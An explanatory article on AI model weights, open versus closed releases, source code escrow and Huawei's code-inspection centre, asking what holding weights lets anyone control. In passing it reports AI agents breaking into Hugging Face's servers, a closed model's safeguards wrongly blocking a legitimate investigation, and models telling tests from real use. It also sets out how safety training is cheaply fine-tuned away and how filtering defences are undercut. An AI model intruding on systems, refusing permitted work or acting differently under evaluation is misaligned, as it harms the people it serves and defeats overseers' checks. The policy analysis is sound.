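# Source code escrow and access to model weights as means of controlling powerful AI

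## What model weights, source code and escrow are

An AI model like those behind chatbots consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a much smaller amount of software that runs them. Most customers never have the file. They send requests over the internet to a company that does, and it sends back answers. Other customers download the file and run the model on their own machines. Two events in 2026 show how differently these two groups are affected when someone decides that a model should stop running.

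On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time and that the company must disable both models for all its customers. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, Anthropic cut everyone off because it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Aicentral's newsletter piece *Grounded* reports that requests to either model returned errors by 9:59 that evening. Customers got Fable 5 back from 1 July, after the Department of Commerce had lifted the controls, but firms that had built products on the model had no say in when access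 stopped or resumed.

On 15 October Meta released the weights of a model called Muse Spark Open for anyone to download. Engadget's *Meta built a huge open-weight AI model for Macs* (2026) reports that two linked Apple desktop computers with a terabyte of memory between them can hold the whole model. An office that has downloaded the weights can run the model on those two machines without sending requests anywhere else. If a government ordered Meta to take the file off the internet, the office's copy would still work, and the government would have to find the office to stop it.

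A good deal of AI policy now depends on whether a file is kept in one building or another. Developers guard their weights, some customers want a copy in case the supplier fails, and governments look for a way to switch off a dangerous system. All of them need to know what control over an AI system they would and would not gain by holding its weights or code.

### Training, architecture and inference

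A language model is a long series of calculations. It converts text into numbers, passes them through a series of layers, and outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In its simplest form, a layer computes y = f(Wx + b), where x is the list of input numbers, W is a table of learned numbers called weights, b is a list of learned numbers called biases, and f is a fixed nonlinear function that lets stacked layers do more than a single layer can. In ordinary usage, both "weights" and "parameters" refer to W and b together. The architecture specifies how many layers the model has, how wide they are, and how each feeds the next.

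Training sets a model's weights. They start as random values, so the model at first produces nonsense. A training program feeds the model text, compares its prediction of the next token with the token that follows, and computes a number L for the size of the error. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, w → w − η·∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size. After many repetitions over an enormous quantity of text, the model produces fluent and often correct continuations. People don't write the weights by hand, and they can't work out the model's abilities by reading them the way a programmer reads a program.

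Developers then train the model further to follow instructions, reason at length or refuse certain requests, which also changes the weights. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that gains in capability increasingly come from techniques used at this later stage and from letting models use more computing power while they work on an answer, so someone with more hardware can get more out of the same weights.

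Inference means running a finished model. The program passes the user's text through the model's layers and generates output one token at a time. The weights stay fixed, so use does not degrade the model, and copies work equally well wherever they are run.

Someone who has a model's weights can run it without paying for training, which is the expensive part. RAND (2024), an American research organisation that interviewed 32 experts for its study of weight security, cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens, so the money spent training GPT-4 would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. Besides the weights, RAND names only two things the holder needs: computing power for inference and the model's architecture.

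The architecture is hard to keep secret. RAND points out that it is a small piece of information which many engineers must know, that one engineer can carry it out of a company in their head, and that an outsider might infer it from the structure of the weights. The model card of *Kimi K3*, a large Chinese model from Moonshot AI, summarises the architecture in a table of some twenty lines. The table lists, among other things, 2.8 trillion parameters, 93 layers and 896 "experts" (sub-networks that specialise during training), 16 of which the model selects for each token. A full specification is longer, but still tiny compared with the 2.8 trillion parameters themselves.

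### How large the file is and what a copy costs

RAND estimated in 2024 that the weights of frontier models, the most capable of their time, took up terabytes, and expected them to grow. Developers of closed models seldom publish sizes, so the most reliable recent figures come from models that anyone can download. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, takes up 1.56 terabytes, according to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026).

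A model's file size is its number of parameters multiplied by the number of bits each one occupies. Dividing Kimi K3's file size by its parameter count gives about four and a half bits per parameter. At the 16 bits common in earlier models, the same 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 5.6 terabytes. File sizes have therefore not grown in proportion to parameter counts, and RAND's order-of-magnitude estimate still holds two years later for a model far larger than most of those RAND considered.

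A 1.56-terabyte file fits on a single consumer hard drive and takes about three and a half hours to transfer at one gigabit per second. Digital files also copy without loss. For example, *Kimi K3 GGUF*, uploaded to the model-sharing site Hugging Face by the user hudabey, is a version of the model repackaged for different software. The uploader claims that every expert weight in it is bit-identical to Moonshot's release, which anyone with both sets of weights can check. Copying leaves the original in place, so its owner may be unable to tell from the file itself that a copy exists.

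Running the copy costs more than making it. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for any one token, but all the weights have to be in or near fast memory because the next token may use different experts. For Muse Spark Open, a smaller model, Engadget puts the price of a workable set of four desktop computers at roughly $38,000. That is steep for a hobbyist, but a company, a government ministry or a criminal group with some income could afford it.

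### Closed and open weights

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights and lets others use the model only through a service. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compares a model to a helper. He says some companies control your dealings with the helper, while others let you "take home" the helper and do as you like.

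The terms "open" and "closed" describe models, not companies or countries. Anthropic's Claude models are closed. OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind keep some models closed and publish the weights of others. Moonshot AI, which is based in Beijing, publishes the weights of its strongest model. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that the French company Mistral put the model's weights online in October 2026.

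People often apply the looser label "open source" to the same models. CBS News reserves it for models whose source code is public and counts Kimi as both open-weight and open-source. Willison, a software developer who follows these releases closely, credits Moonshot with consistently writing "open weight" in its own materials, because the licence carries restrictions that an open-source licence would not. Moonshot's licence is free of charge and lets anyone use, copy, modify and sell the model, but a business that sells access to it must first sign a separate agreement if its group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months.

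Such a clause is a promise that a court can enforce against a company that can be located. The file contains nothing that measures the licensee's revenue or stops the model from running when that revenue reaches $20 million.

### Three kinds of source code

Source code is text that programmers write and read, and that a computer turns into a working program. With ordinary software, such as an accounting program, anyone who has the complete source code and the tools to build it has the program. An AI model's code is separate from its weights. The Kimi K3 licence, for example, lists the weights, configuration files, inference code and training code separately. Three kinds of code are used with a model, and they differ greatly in how useful they are to someone who lacks the weights.

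Training code prepares the data, spreads the work over thousands of processors and carries out the weight updates described above. It contains much of what a developer has learned about making good models, but it cannot produce one without data and computing power. RAND estimates that GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years to train (one GPU-year is a year's work by one graphics processor), and repeats a rumour that the training data exceeded ten terabytes. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that Moonshot published three pieces of its training infrastructure along with Kimi K3's weights. Readers may learn a great deal from that code, but training code is most useful to a rival laboratory that already has the data and processors to train a comparable model. It is of very little use to a customer who only wants to keep using a model.

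Inference code loads the weights and runs the model. For open-weight models, this code is easy to get and nearly interchangeable. Moonshot's download page gives short commands for running Kimi K3 with vLLM or SGLang, two free programs that other people maintain. Muse Spark Open works with both and with at least five more, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, An 816-Billion-Parameter Open-Weight AI Model*. Running a closed model from its weights would be harder, because no public program has been adapted to an unpublished architecture, but competent engineers could do that with far less work than retraining the model would take.

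The last kind is the code that connects a model to users and other software. It passes on the user's request, adds the developer's standing instructions, lets the model search files or run commands, and filters what goes in and out. Much of what customers see as the product is this code, and a company can own all of it without owning the model. Cursor, a popular programming tool, ran partly on OpenAI's models when Elon Musk's company SpaceX bought it. On 28 August 2026 OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying the models, and proposed 12 November as the cutoff date. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that OpenAI could not be confident SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI instead extended access past the deadline, and the two companies signed a new agreement in early December, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to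 cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

For three months, then, a company that had all of its own source code depended on another company's decision for part of what that code could do. The tool, by then renamed Grok Build, also supports models from other suppliers, so its owner could have used those instead. Connecting code keeps some of its value when one model becomes unavailable, if another model of similar quality is for sale.

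### Escrow

In escrow, one party deposits an asset with a third party, who hands it to a named beneficiary only if an agreed event, the release condition, happens. In source code escrow, the asset is a program's source code, the beneficiary is usually a business that relies on the program, and the typical release condition is the supplier's insolvency.

Escrow developed for ordinary software, where a deposit of the source code can be enough to keep a program usable. The customers who lost Fable 5 in June 2026 would have needed the model's weights and machines to run them on, as well as the code.

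### Where copies exist

It is natural to picture a closed model's weights as one file in one vault. RAND's list of the places in which a developer has to protect them corrects that picture. There are five:

- Training. The weights come into being here, and the training program saves them at intervals so that a hardware fault does not destroy weeks of work. Versions saved near the end are almost as capable as the final one.
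- Research. Staff experiment on finished large models, for example by fine-tuning them, which means training them a little further and so producing new versions of the weights.
- Internal deployment. The developer's own employees use the model in their work, sometimes before the public can.
- Public service. Customers send requests through an application programming interface (API), a channel by which one program calls on another. Each group of processors that answers them needs the weights in its memory, so a busy service runs many identical copies at once.
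- On-premises deployment. A separate organisation runs the model independently, on equipment of its own.

A developer can stop all use of a model only if it has exclusive possession, meaning control of every working copy. Ordinary business creates more copies and limits how well the developer can isolate them. A saved version from training can be kept on a disconnected machine, but RAND notes that commercial models have to be available online around the clock, which rules out the strictest kinds of isolation.

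Model weights are easier to confine than source code, because engineers have to read source code to do their jobs, whereas most people who work with a model only need its answers. A company can therefore keep the weights on a few closely watched systems and let everyone else send requests to those. RAND calls for this concentration starting at the second of its five security levels and describes it as a prerequisite for many other forms of control. On-premises deployment puts a copy outside those systems, so the developer has to rely on the customer's security and on any technical locks that come with the file. Once a model is published and anyone can download it, RAND observes, securing particular copies no longer has any value.

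## What possession of the weights lets the holder do

Anyone with a working copy of a model's weights can run the model, copy it, alter it, inspect it, pass it on, withhold it from others or delete it. But withholding or deleting a copy affects other people only if no one else has one, and even a developer's own copies are spread over several places.

### What one copy is enough for

A holder who runs the model on their own machines needs no account and leaves no record with the developer. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer that publishes weights can no longer decide who gets access, monitor use, or roll back a release that turns out badly. The framework comes partly from Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its own models' weights, so it isn't a closed-model competitor's criticism of open weights. A developer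 loses the same controls over a stolen copy.

Much of the protection around a commercial model is separate software, such as filters that check requests and answers. Someone who holds the weights can run the model without these filters. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) calls them trivial to disable for anyone who has the model.

Copying is cheap enough that a holder who expects a court order can put a second copy in another country in an afternoon.

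Altering a model usually means fine-tuning it. Bengio and colleagues mention adapting open-weight models to minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking. The change affects only the holder's copy and models derived from it. This is a problem when the developer wants to correct a fault in every copy. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with over three million downloads a month. OpenAI can publish a corrected version, but each user decides whether to install it.

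The holder can inspect a model by recording the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text, changing some of them, and seeing how the answer changes. A service that returns only answers doesn't allow this kind of inspection, and Tse and colleagues note that some safety research depends on it. Attackers can also use the weights to look for weaknesses that a similar closed model may share. An inspector needs only one copy, but has to know that it matches the version in public use. Comparing cryptographic fingerprints of the two files would show whether they match, provided the developer lets someone fingerprint the file in use.

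Anyone who holds a single copy of the weights, lawfully or not, can also put it online and permanently end the other holders' exclusive possession.

### Why a copy does not give a veto

A model stays in use as long as one holder with a copy and suitable machines is willing to run it, so an authority that wants to stop it must reach every such holder. If the authority has a probability p of finding and shutting down each copy, independently of the others, it stops all n copies with probability pⁿ. When p is 95 percent, it has about a 60 percent chance of stopping ten copies and about an 8 percent chance of stopping fifty. Real copies aren't independent, since one order to a cloud company may shut down twenty at once and one fugitive may hide several, but the chance of stopping every copy still falls as the number of separate holders grows.

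A developer that wants to destroy a model has to erase every copy, including saved versions and any on a customer's premises. It is also hard to prove that every copy has been erased, because a holder can show that a particular file is gone but not that no other copy exists.

Withholding a model has even less effect when people can download a similar one. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. CBS News reports that Hugging Face wanted help from closed Claude models in its investigation, but their safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead. An attacker blocked by a closed model could have switched to the same open-weight models.

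### An example with five copies

A developer might serve a model from copies of its weights in three clouds, while a regulator holds a fourth copy on deposit and a thief has a fifth. All five copies are identical, and each holder can read its own.

The developer learns that the model gives useful help with weapons and switches it off in all three clouds, so customers lose access within minutes. The thief's copy keeps running, and the developer may not know where it is. The regulator can keep testing its own copy, which helps it investigate what went wrong.

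If the developer refuses to switch the model off, the regulator can delete its deposited copy, but the three clouds will go on serving customers. To stop them, the regulator needs a legal order against the developer or the cloud companies, and it could issue that order without holding a copy. If only one cloud company obeys, the developer can move the work to the other two. The thief can't stop anyone else's copy either, but can make the model practically impossible to stop by publishing the weights.

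A regulator could also get a veto if each cloud copy of the weights were encrypted and the machines needed a key from the regulator every time they loaded it. The regulator could then refuse the key, but this would work only on copies that depend on it.

| Who | Can run the model | Can alter it | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes, in three clouds | Yes, its own copies | The three cloud copies |
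| One cloud company | Only if it can read the weights on its machines | Only if it can read them | The copy on its machines |
| Regulator with a deposited copy | Yes, with enough chips and staff | Yes, its own copy | Its own copy |
| Thief with a readable copy | Yes, with enough chips and staff | Yes, the stolen copy | The stolen copy |
| Regulator with only the key | No | No | The cloud copies, when they next need the key |

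Whoever can cut off the processors also has a veto on the same terms, because they can stop the copies running on them. Hardware that would tie a copy firmly to a key or a machine is still partly a research goal. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank what the field should work on. Confidential computing, which keeps data unreadable outside the hardware that processes it, ranked fourth in importance. A tamper-proof hardware module for weights, which engineers have yet to design and build, ranked eighth.

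### What it costs to remove safeguards

Training a model to refuse certain requests changes its weights, so the model still refuses them after a holder switches off the filters outside it. Further fine-tuning can undo this training.

The best-known figure for the cost of undoing a model's safety training is an old one, for Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model from 2023. Lermen and colleagues did it for under $200 of computing, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Adam Hadley, director of Tech Against Terrorism, appears to cite the same experiment in CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal published at West Point, and says that the model afterwards refused only about one percent of requests.

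Newer models have not done much better. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, with 40 trials for each pairing of model and method. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 (refusal or useless) to 1 (full and convincing help), and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its score on a general knowledge and reasoning test. Every model had at least one result above 0.74, including five versions that other researchers had hardened against tampering.

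The 90 percent condition matters because careless fine-tuning can produce a model that agrees to every request but knows very little. Hossain and colleagues found that some of their models looked harmful by the score alone but had lost much of the ability needed to give useful help.

Their main comparison covers models with up to 8 billion parameters, and some further tests cover models with 32 and 70 billion. All are far smaller than Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion. There is less evidence for the largest models. Hadley writes in CTC Sentinel that researchers have removed refusals from Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, but that at this scale the result is uncertain and the model often gets worse. In his own pilot test of 27 models of various sizes, third parties had already removed the safety training from two. One of these complied with 89 percent of terrorism-related requests and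 the other with all of them. Two models are a small sample, and the compliance rates don't show whether the answers were correct.

A person who wants a model that cannot refuse requests can download one that someone else has modified. CBS News counted more than 8,000 entries on Hugging Face under "abliterated", the usual word for a model whose ability to refuse has been removed. The count may include many versions of the same model, but it shows that the work of a few skilled people reaches users who could not have done it themselves.

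### Making safeguards harder to remove

A model that has learned something dangerous still has that knowledge in its weights after being trained to refuse, so some researchers try to keep such knowledge out from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats.

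The filter had two stages. The first passed any document with fewer than two suspect terms from a keyword list, which cleared over 90 percent of the collection with almost no computing. A small language model then classified the rest. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document the keywords flagged, about 8 percent of the documents in the main phase of training. Filtering took less than one percent of the computing used for training, and the models trained on filtered data did as well on unrelated subjects as the one trained on unfiltered data.

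The team then attacked its own models by fine-tuning them on the missing subject. Earlier defences had failed within a few hundred training steps, but the filtered models had still learned little about the subject after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles did not undo the effect of the filtering either, though it quickly undid a rival defence applied after training.

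The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost around $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour. Withstanding that attack is an advance on earlier defences, but it is little evidence of how the filtered models would fare against an attacker who can spend a thousand times as much. The models could also use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. Adding a second defence reduced this, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together.

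Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, question whether the missing information explains the resistance. They note that different weights can compute the same function. If a model's output depends on the product of two weights, u and v, then the pair 1 and 1 gives the same output as the pair 4 and ¼. But a training step of size η changes the product by roughly −ηg(u² + v²), where g is the slope of the error with respect to the product. Since u² + v² is 2 for the first pair and just over 16 for the second, the second model learns about eight times as fast. The number of training steps a model withstands therefore depends partly on which of several equivalent sets of weights it uses, and a holder can switch between them.

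They tested this on the released *Deep Ignorance* models with a 293-step attack. On the questions used for fine-tuning, the filtered model scored 58.5 percent in its original form and 69.3 percent after rescaling, against 68.9 percent for the unfiltered model. On unseen questions, which test knowledge better, rescaling raised the filtered model's score from 45.3 to 54.0 percent, while the unfiltered model scored 60.0. The gap shrank from about 15 points to 6, in three runs that varied by several points each. The experiment undermines the claim that filtering guarantees slow relearning, but it doesn't show that filtering is useless, and its attack was much shorter than the 10,000-step one in the original study.

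How well filtering works also depends on the subject. Casper and colleagues review evidence that removing a whole scientific field from the training data protects more durably than removing examples of bad behaviour, such as abusive language. One team reported that filtering was ineffective on OpenAI's gpt-oss. It is unclear how well filtering would work for computer security, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning will undo any safeguard, so a defence can only increase the resources this takes.

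### Chips, code and staff

The holder needs machines to run the model. NVIDIA lists the H100 and H200 chips as suitable for Kimi K2.5, an earlier model in the same series as Kimi K3. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights would need twelve of them, before counting the memory needed for conversations in progress. Servers commonly hold eight such chips, so the practical minimum is two servers, with sixteen chips in total, which leaves about 700 gigabytes of working memory.

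At the same assumed $3 per chip-hour, sixteen chips cost about $35,000 a month. That is close to the one-off price of the four desktop computers that can run the smaller Muse Spark Open, although the servers can handle many more users at once. Memory determines the minimum number of chips because the model needs relatively little arithmetic. Each token takes roughly two operations for each of the 104 billion parameters in use, or about 208 billion in total, and one H200 can perform several hundred trillion operations a second.

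Altering the model can take much more memory. Retraining all the weights requires storing several more numbers for each one, and engineers often allow 16 bytes per parameter in total. For Kimi K3 that comes to about 45 terabytes, or the memory of some 320 H200s. Cheaper methods still have to load the whole model, but they train a small add-on and leave the original weights fixed. This made it possible to remove a 70-billion-parameter model's refusals for under $200.

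Tse and colleagues argue that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes enough computing and expertise to confine the risk of misuse mainly to well-resourced groups. This fairly describes the first group to alter a model, but once that group publishes its version, everyone else needs only the machines to run it, or an account with a company that rents them out.

Someone who steals a closed model also has to write or adapt the inference code. A state agency or a rival developer could assemble the chips, code and engineers needed to run it. A lone criminal would find a stolen frontier model harder to use than to sell.

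### How a copy loses its value

A stolen copy of the best model in the world does not degrade, but it gives its holder an advantage only until an equally good model is free to download. How long that takes depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

Bengio and colleagues put the lag at about a year, using 2025 figures from Epoch AI, a research group that combines many test results into one scale of capability. Epoch AI's 2026 estimate is about four months. A thief's advantage lasts for whatever remains of the lag when the weights are stolen. A copy stolen three months after the model's release would therefore stay ahead of the free alternatives for about nine months on the older estimate, and about one month on the newer one.

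The lag on a particular task can differ greatly from the average. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack against a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to CTC Sentinel, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the most capable American systems reached step 28.5. In a separate test, NIST reports, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of software break-in in 41 attempts, while the strongest models achieved it in 20 of 41 on average. But Moonshot says that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. Someone who wanted a model for attacking networks would therefore have had more to gain from stealing a closed one than someone who wanted a model for programming.

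A copy of a model's weights loses its advantage over other models as better ones appear, which makes stealing it less profitable, but it keeps its abilities. A business that holds a copy to keep a product going may find a two-year-old model adequate. A model that can help with a dangerous task can still do so when better ones exist, and safeguards that developers add to later versions don't affect whoever holds the old copy.

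### What the weights do not tell the holder

Someone who has the weights cannot simply read them to learn how the model works. Researchers can trace parts of a model's computation, but Bengio and colleagues find that developers have so far made little use of these methods in production systems. Casper and colleagues write that no practical theory predicts which abilities will emerge from a given architecture and set of training data. A regulator with a deposited copy would therefore learn about the model mainly by testing it, much as a customer does, though with more freedom to alter it and look inside. Testing has become less reliable because models more often distinguish a test from real use.

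Changing a model's weights gives only rough control over its behavior. Fine-tuning on harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals. Hossain and colleagues compared models before and after their developers trained them to follow instructions. This training appeared to affect resistance to tampering in opposite directions for Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3. OpenAI had GPT-4o's weights, code and training data, as well as the people who built it, but still released an update that it had to withdraw.

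## How source code escrow works and what outside access to code has achieved

Engineers can read and correct source code, unlike weights. For decades, escrow agents have held copies of it for customers, and some governments have inspected the code of products they distrusted or tried to hold the keys to them. Both practices are much older than today's AI models, and their record shows where an outside copy helps and where it fails.

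### The agreement, step by step

A software company usually gives customers only object code, which a computer can run but programmers cannot easily repair, and treats the source code as a trade secret. Under an escrow agreement, the company (the depositor) gives the source code to a third party (the escrow agent), which holds it for the customer (the beneficiary). SourceFile's *SourceFlex Software Escrow Agreement* (2000), a standard form from a Californian agent, sets out each step.

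The depositor hands over the source code, its documentation and instructions for compiling it into a working program. It also promises that a reasonably skilled programmer could use these materials to maintain and correct the software without help. After each new release to the customer, the depositor has 30 days to deposit the matching code. A company that releases a version every week can therefore comply with the contract while its deposit is four versions behind.

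SourceFile has no duty to check whether the deposit contains the source code. It runs some basic tests and reports the results, and the beneficiary can demand a full technical verification at its own expense. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes a similar choice between integrity tests and full verification in the standard terms of NCC, another escrow agent. An integrity test typically confirms only that someone can open the files and that they contain no viruses, so a deposit can pass it and still be useless. Full verification can go as far as building the program on a clean machine from the deposit alone, then comparing the result with the version the customer uses.

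SourceFile's form allows release if the depositor requests it, if the depositor ceases to do business in the ordinary course, or if some other event shows with reasonable certainty that the depositor cannot or will not meet its obligations. In *Software Source Code Escrow Agreements*, the lawyer Sonia Baldia lists narrower triggers that many contracts add, such as abandoning the product, laying off much of the staff who maintain it, or a change of ownership. A broad condition covers more situations but gives the depositor more to dispute.

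If a supplier stops responding to repair requests, the customer notifies SourceFile that a release condition has occurred, and SourceFile forwards the notice to the supplier. If the supplier does not reply within 30 days, SourceFile gives the customer a copy of the code. If the supplier replies that the condition has not occurred, or that it has fixed the problem, SourceFile keeps the code until both sides instruct it jointly or a court or arbitrator decides. The procedure therefore works best when the supplier has vanished, because a supplier that is still trading but neglecting its product can block the release by sending such a reply.

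A customer that obtains the code does not own it. Under SourceFile's form, the customer may use the code only to maintain and support the software it already licenses, unless the licence provides otherwise. The customer must keep the code confidential and destroy it if the licence ends.

### When the supplier is insolvent

Customers usually want escrow in case their supplier goes bankrupt, but bankruptcy is also when the supplier's contracts are least secure. US law lets a bankrupt company's trustee, who manages its affairs for the creditors, reject a contract under which both sides still have duties. In 1985 a federal appeals court held that a bankrupt licensor could use this power to end a licensee's right to the licensed technology. Congress responded in 1988 by adding section 365(n) to the Bankruptcy Code.

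If the trustee rejects a licence of intellectual property, section 365(n) lets the licensee either treat the licence as ended and claim damages alongside the other creditors, or keep the rights it had just before the bankruptcy for the rest of the licence term and any extension it is entitled to. Those rights include rights under any agreement "supplementary" to the licence, so escrow contracts commonly state that they are supplementary. The trustee may not interfere with the licensee's contractual right to obtain the intellectual property from someone else, such as an escrow agent.

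A licensee that keeps its rights must continue paying royalties and cannot deduct what the bankrupt company owes it. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis, "royalties" is broad enough to include licence fees. The trustee, however, no longer has to provide maintenance or support. If the contract charges one sum for the licence and support together, the licensee may have to pay for support it no longer receives, so Morgan Lewis recommends pricing the two separately.

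Section 365(n) protects licensees, but a customer of a hosted service may not be one. The customer never receives a copy of the program, so a trustee could argue that it bought a service, not a licence of intellectual property. Escrow London's *SaaS Escrow Single Beneficiary Agreement Template* (2021), a contract for hosted software, describes the customer as holding a licence and invokes section 365(n). That wording helps the customer's argument, but a court would still look at what the customer had bought.

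### Why deposits fail

According to Baldia, many disputes arise because the parties never agreed on what the depositor must hand over, how often it must update the deposit, or how anyone would check it. Even under a well-drafted contract, a supplier that is running out of money has little reason to spend its engineers' time on escrow, so the deposit is likely to become outdated in the months before the customer needs it. The supplier may also stop paying the escrow agent. SourceFile can end the agreement if a fee remains unpaid 30 days after it gives notice, unless the customer pays it.

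Even an up-to-date deposit may not compile. Compiling a large program requires the right versions of the compiler and of many components written by other companies, as well as settings that may exist only on one engineer's machine. Baldia therefore recommends including build scripts and third-party software in the deposit. Escrow London requires a list of third-party suppliers, but leaves the customer to obtain licences from them after the code is released from escrow.

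The knowledge of the people who wrote the program is harder to deposit. Escrow London asks for the names and contact details of staff who understand how the product works, and some agreements lift any ban on hiring the supplier's employees once the release condition occurs, but neither measure obliges those people to help. SourceFile's form has the depositor promise that a programmer will need no help, but by the time a customer discovers that the promise was false, the depositor may have no money to pay damages. The customer could recover little from an agent such as Escrow London, which limits its total liability to the annual escrow fees.

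Suppliers with many customers often keep one deposit for all of them under a master agreement. Morgan Lewis warns that the master agreement's release conditions may not match those a particular customer negotiated in its licence. A customer can then have a right to the code under its licence while the escrow agent, who follows the master agreement, has no authority to release it.

### Hosted software

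When a supplier hosts its software, both the program and the customer's data are on computers that the supplier rents from a cloud company. A customer that received only the source code would have lost its data and would have to build a new service from the code before resuming work.

Escrow London's template extends the deposit to the running service. Within 20 business days, the supplier must hand over the source code and the usernames, passwords, keys and authentication tokens that give full access to its cloud accounts. It must send new credentials whenever they change. At agreed intervals, it copies the customer's database to a server that Escrow London maintains. Escrow London may log in to check that the credentials work. After a release, the customer can take over the accounts or copy their contents to its own.

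A deposit that includes credentials is far more useful than one of code alone, but it is also more dangerous if stolen. A thief who took the code would have a trade secret, while one who took the credentials could enter the live service and read or delete its data.

The arrangement also depends on the cloud company, which must consent to the whole agreement under the template. If that company has gone unpaid for months, it may close the accounts before anyone can take them over. A product that runs partly on another company's AI model, as Cursor did, depends on that company in the same way.

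Release is also slow. If the supplier fails to support the product and the customer complains, the supplier has ten business days to fix the failure. It then has ten more to object to a release, and Escrow London has another ten to hand over the material. Without a dispute, these periods total six weeks. If the supplier objects, an arbitrator decides from written documents alone whether it had defaulted. Customers who lost Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 got it back after 19 days, well before such a procedure would have finished.

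It probably would not have helped them anyway. The template excuses a party that fails to perform because of a new government prohibition, and it frees Escrow London from its obligations for as long as the law forbids carrying them out. Commercial escrow protects a customer against its supplier's failure, but gives it very little protection against an order from a government with authority over the supplier and the escrow agent.

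### Huawei's code in Banbury

A government that distrusts a supplier needs access while the supplier is still in business. In November 2010 the Chinese telecommunications manufacturer Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an arrangement with the British government. Staff there examined the source code of equipment that British phone and internet companies used. Huawei owned the centre, but the centre's permanent staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government agency, made the final decision on which products they examined.

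The centre's 38 staff completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to network operators, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board (2019), which supervised the centre for the government. The staff had much more trouble showing that the code they read was the code in use.

Network equipment runs a compiled program, called a binary. To check that it was built from the source code they were given, inspectors compile the source themselves and compare their binary with the one in the network. The two may differ in harmless details, but the inspectors must be able to explain every difference. The centre first tried this in 2011 and failed because Huawei's head office had been sending only part of the code (HCSEC Oversight Board, 2020). Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and appears to have supplied it since 2017.

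Even with the full source code, the centre could not reliably reproduce the binaries. Huawei's build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds, and some of its compilers could produce different output from the same source depending on the machine's settings. Components labelled with the same version number differed significantly. In its 2019 report, the HCSEC Oversight Board concluded that nobody could be confident that the inspected code was precisely the code running in British networks. The centre had matched one product by then, but no British operator could install the matched version because it depended on other software versions their networks did not have.

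A year later the centre had confirmed a match for eight product builds, but the HCSEC Oversight Board still called this a bespoke project and doubted that Huawei would keep it up. The centre also had to analyse different code for each operator, because four operators were using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) again gives a figure of eight builds, and finds no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software during 2020.

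Access to source code therefore does not prove that the code matches the product, and in this case the proof came almost a decade later. Huawei may have been an unusually hard case. The NCSC blamed poor engineering, not interference by the Chinese state, and said that a well-run modern development process would routinely establish that match. But a match proves only that inspectors are reading the right code, and the HCSEC Oversight Board stressed that it gives no assurance that the code is secure or well made.

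The centre's findings did not compel Huawei to act, either. In 2016 the company rejected a report on its build process, but later work confirmed the report's conclusions. In 2019, after the centre found critical flaws in broadband equipment, the NCSC required Huawei to rewrite the faulty code. The rewrite fixed the flaws but introduced another major problem. The government's real power was its control over what operators could buy. In July 2020 it decided to remove Huawei from British 5G networks by 2027. New US sanctions had threatened the company's supply of components, and the NCSC doubted that it could still provide enough assurance for some products.

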